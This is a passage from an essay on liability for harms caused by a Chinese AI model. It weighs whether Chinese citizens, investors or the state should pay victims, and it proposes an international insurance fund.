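| Benefit from AI | Applies to those who gained | Applies to those who gained |
| Ability to pay, with an incentive to control the state (Huseby) | Applies to those who can afford it | Weak, because citizens can't easily control the state |
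| Fair play (King) | Applies | Disputed, as under other undemocratic states |

Many Chinese people may be proud of their country's AI industry and willing to support it without pressure, but an outsider can't reliably tell who they are. A better reason to charge some citizens is that they benefited from the industry. An investor who made a fortune from an AI company gained from its risky business whether or not he could vote, and a levy could recover part of that gain. For most citizens, the gain would be small and hard to measure.

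If the Chinese government could raise $15 billion from the industry, its investors and the officials responsible, the victims would still be $45 billion short. They would do worse than victims of an American model merely because China isn't a democracy. An American taxpayer might ask why she should pay $400 because she has a vote, when a richer person in Shanghai pays nothing. She could be told that her vote and her rights are worth having, but that wouldn't make up the victims' shortfall.

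Under these theories, Chinese taxpayers would not have to pay, but the Chinese state would still owe the $60 billion. It could raise the money by selling assets or taking larger dividends from the companies it owns. Its citizens would lose some of the benefit of that money, but the government could choose sources that cost ordinary people less than a new tax would. If it used general revenue anyway, it would be treating its own citizens unfairly, but it's hard to see why the hospitals should send the money back.

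Insurance would make the difference between the countries less important. If the companies didn't pay a premium of $600 million a year, spreading it over roughly a billion Chinese adults would cost each about 60 cents a year. Those adults would still have had no say, but the charge would be much easier to justify than a sudden bill for $60 billion. An international fund could collect such premiums from every country that hosts powerful AI companies and pay victims without first deciding which countries' citizens had authorised the risk. Tran doubts that the United States and China trust each other enough to set up such a fund, and China stayed out of the main nuclear liability treaties.
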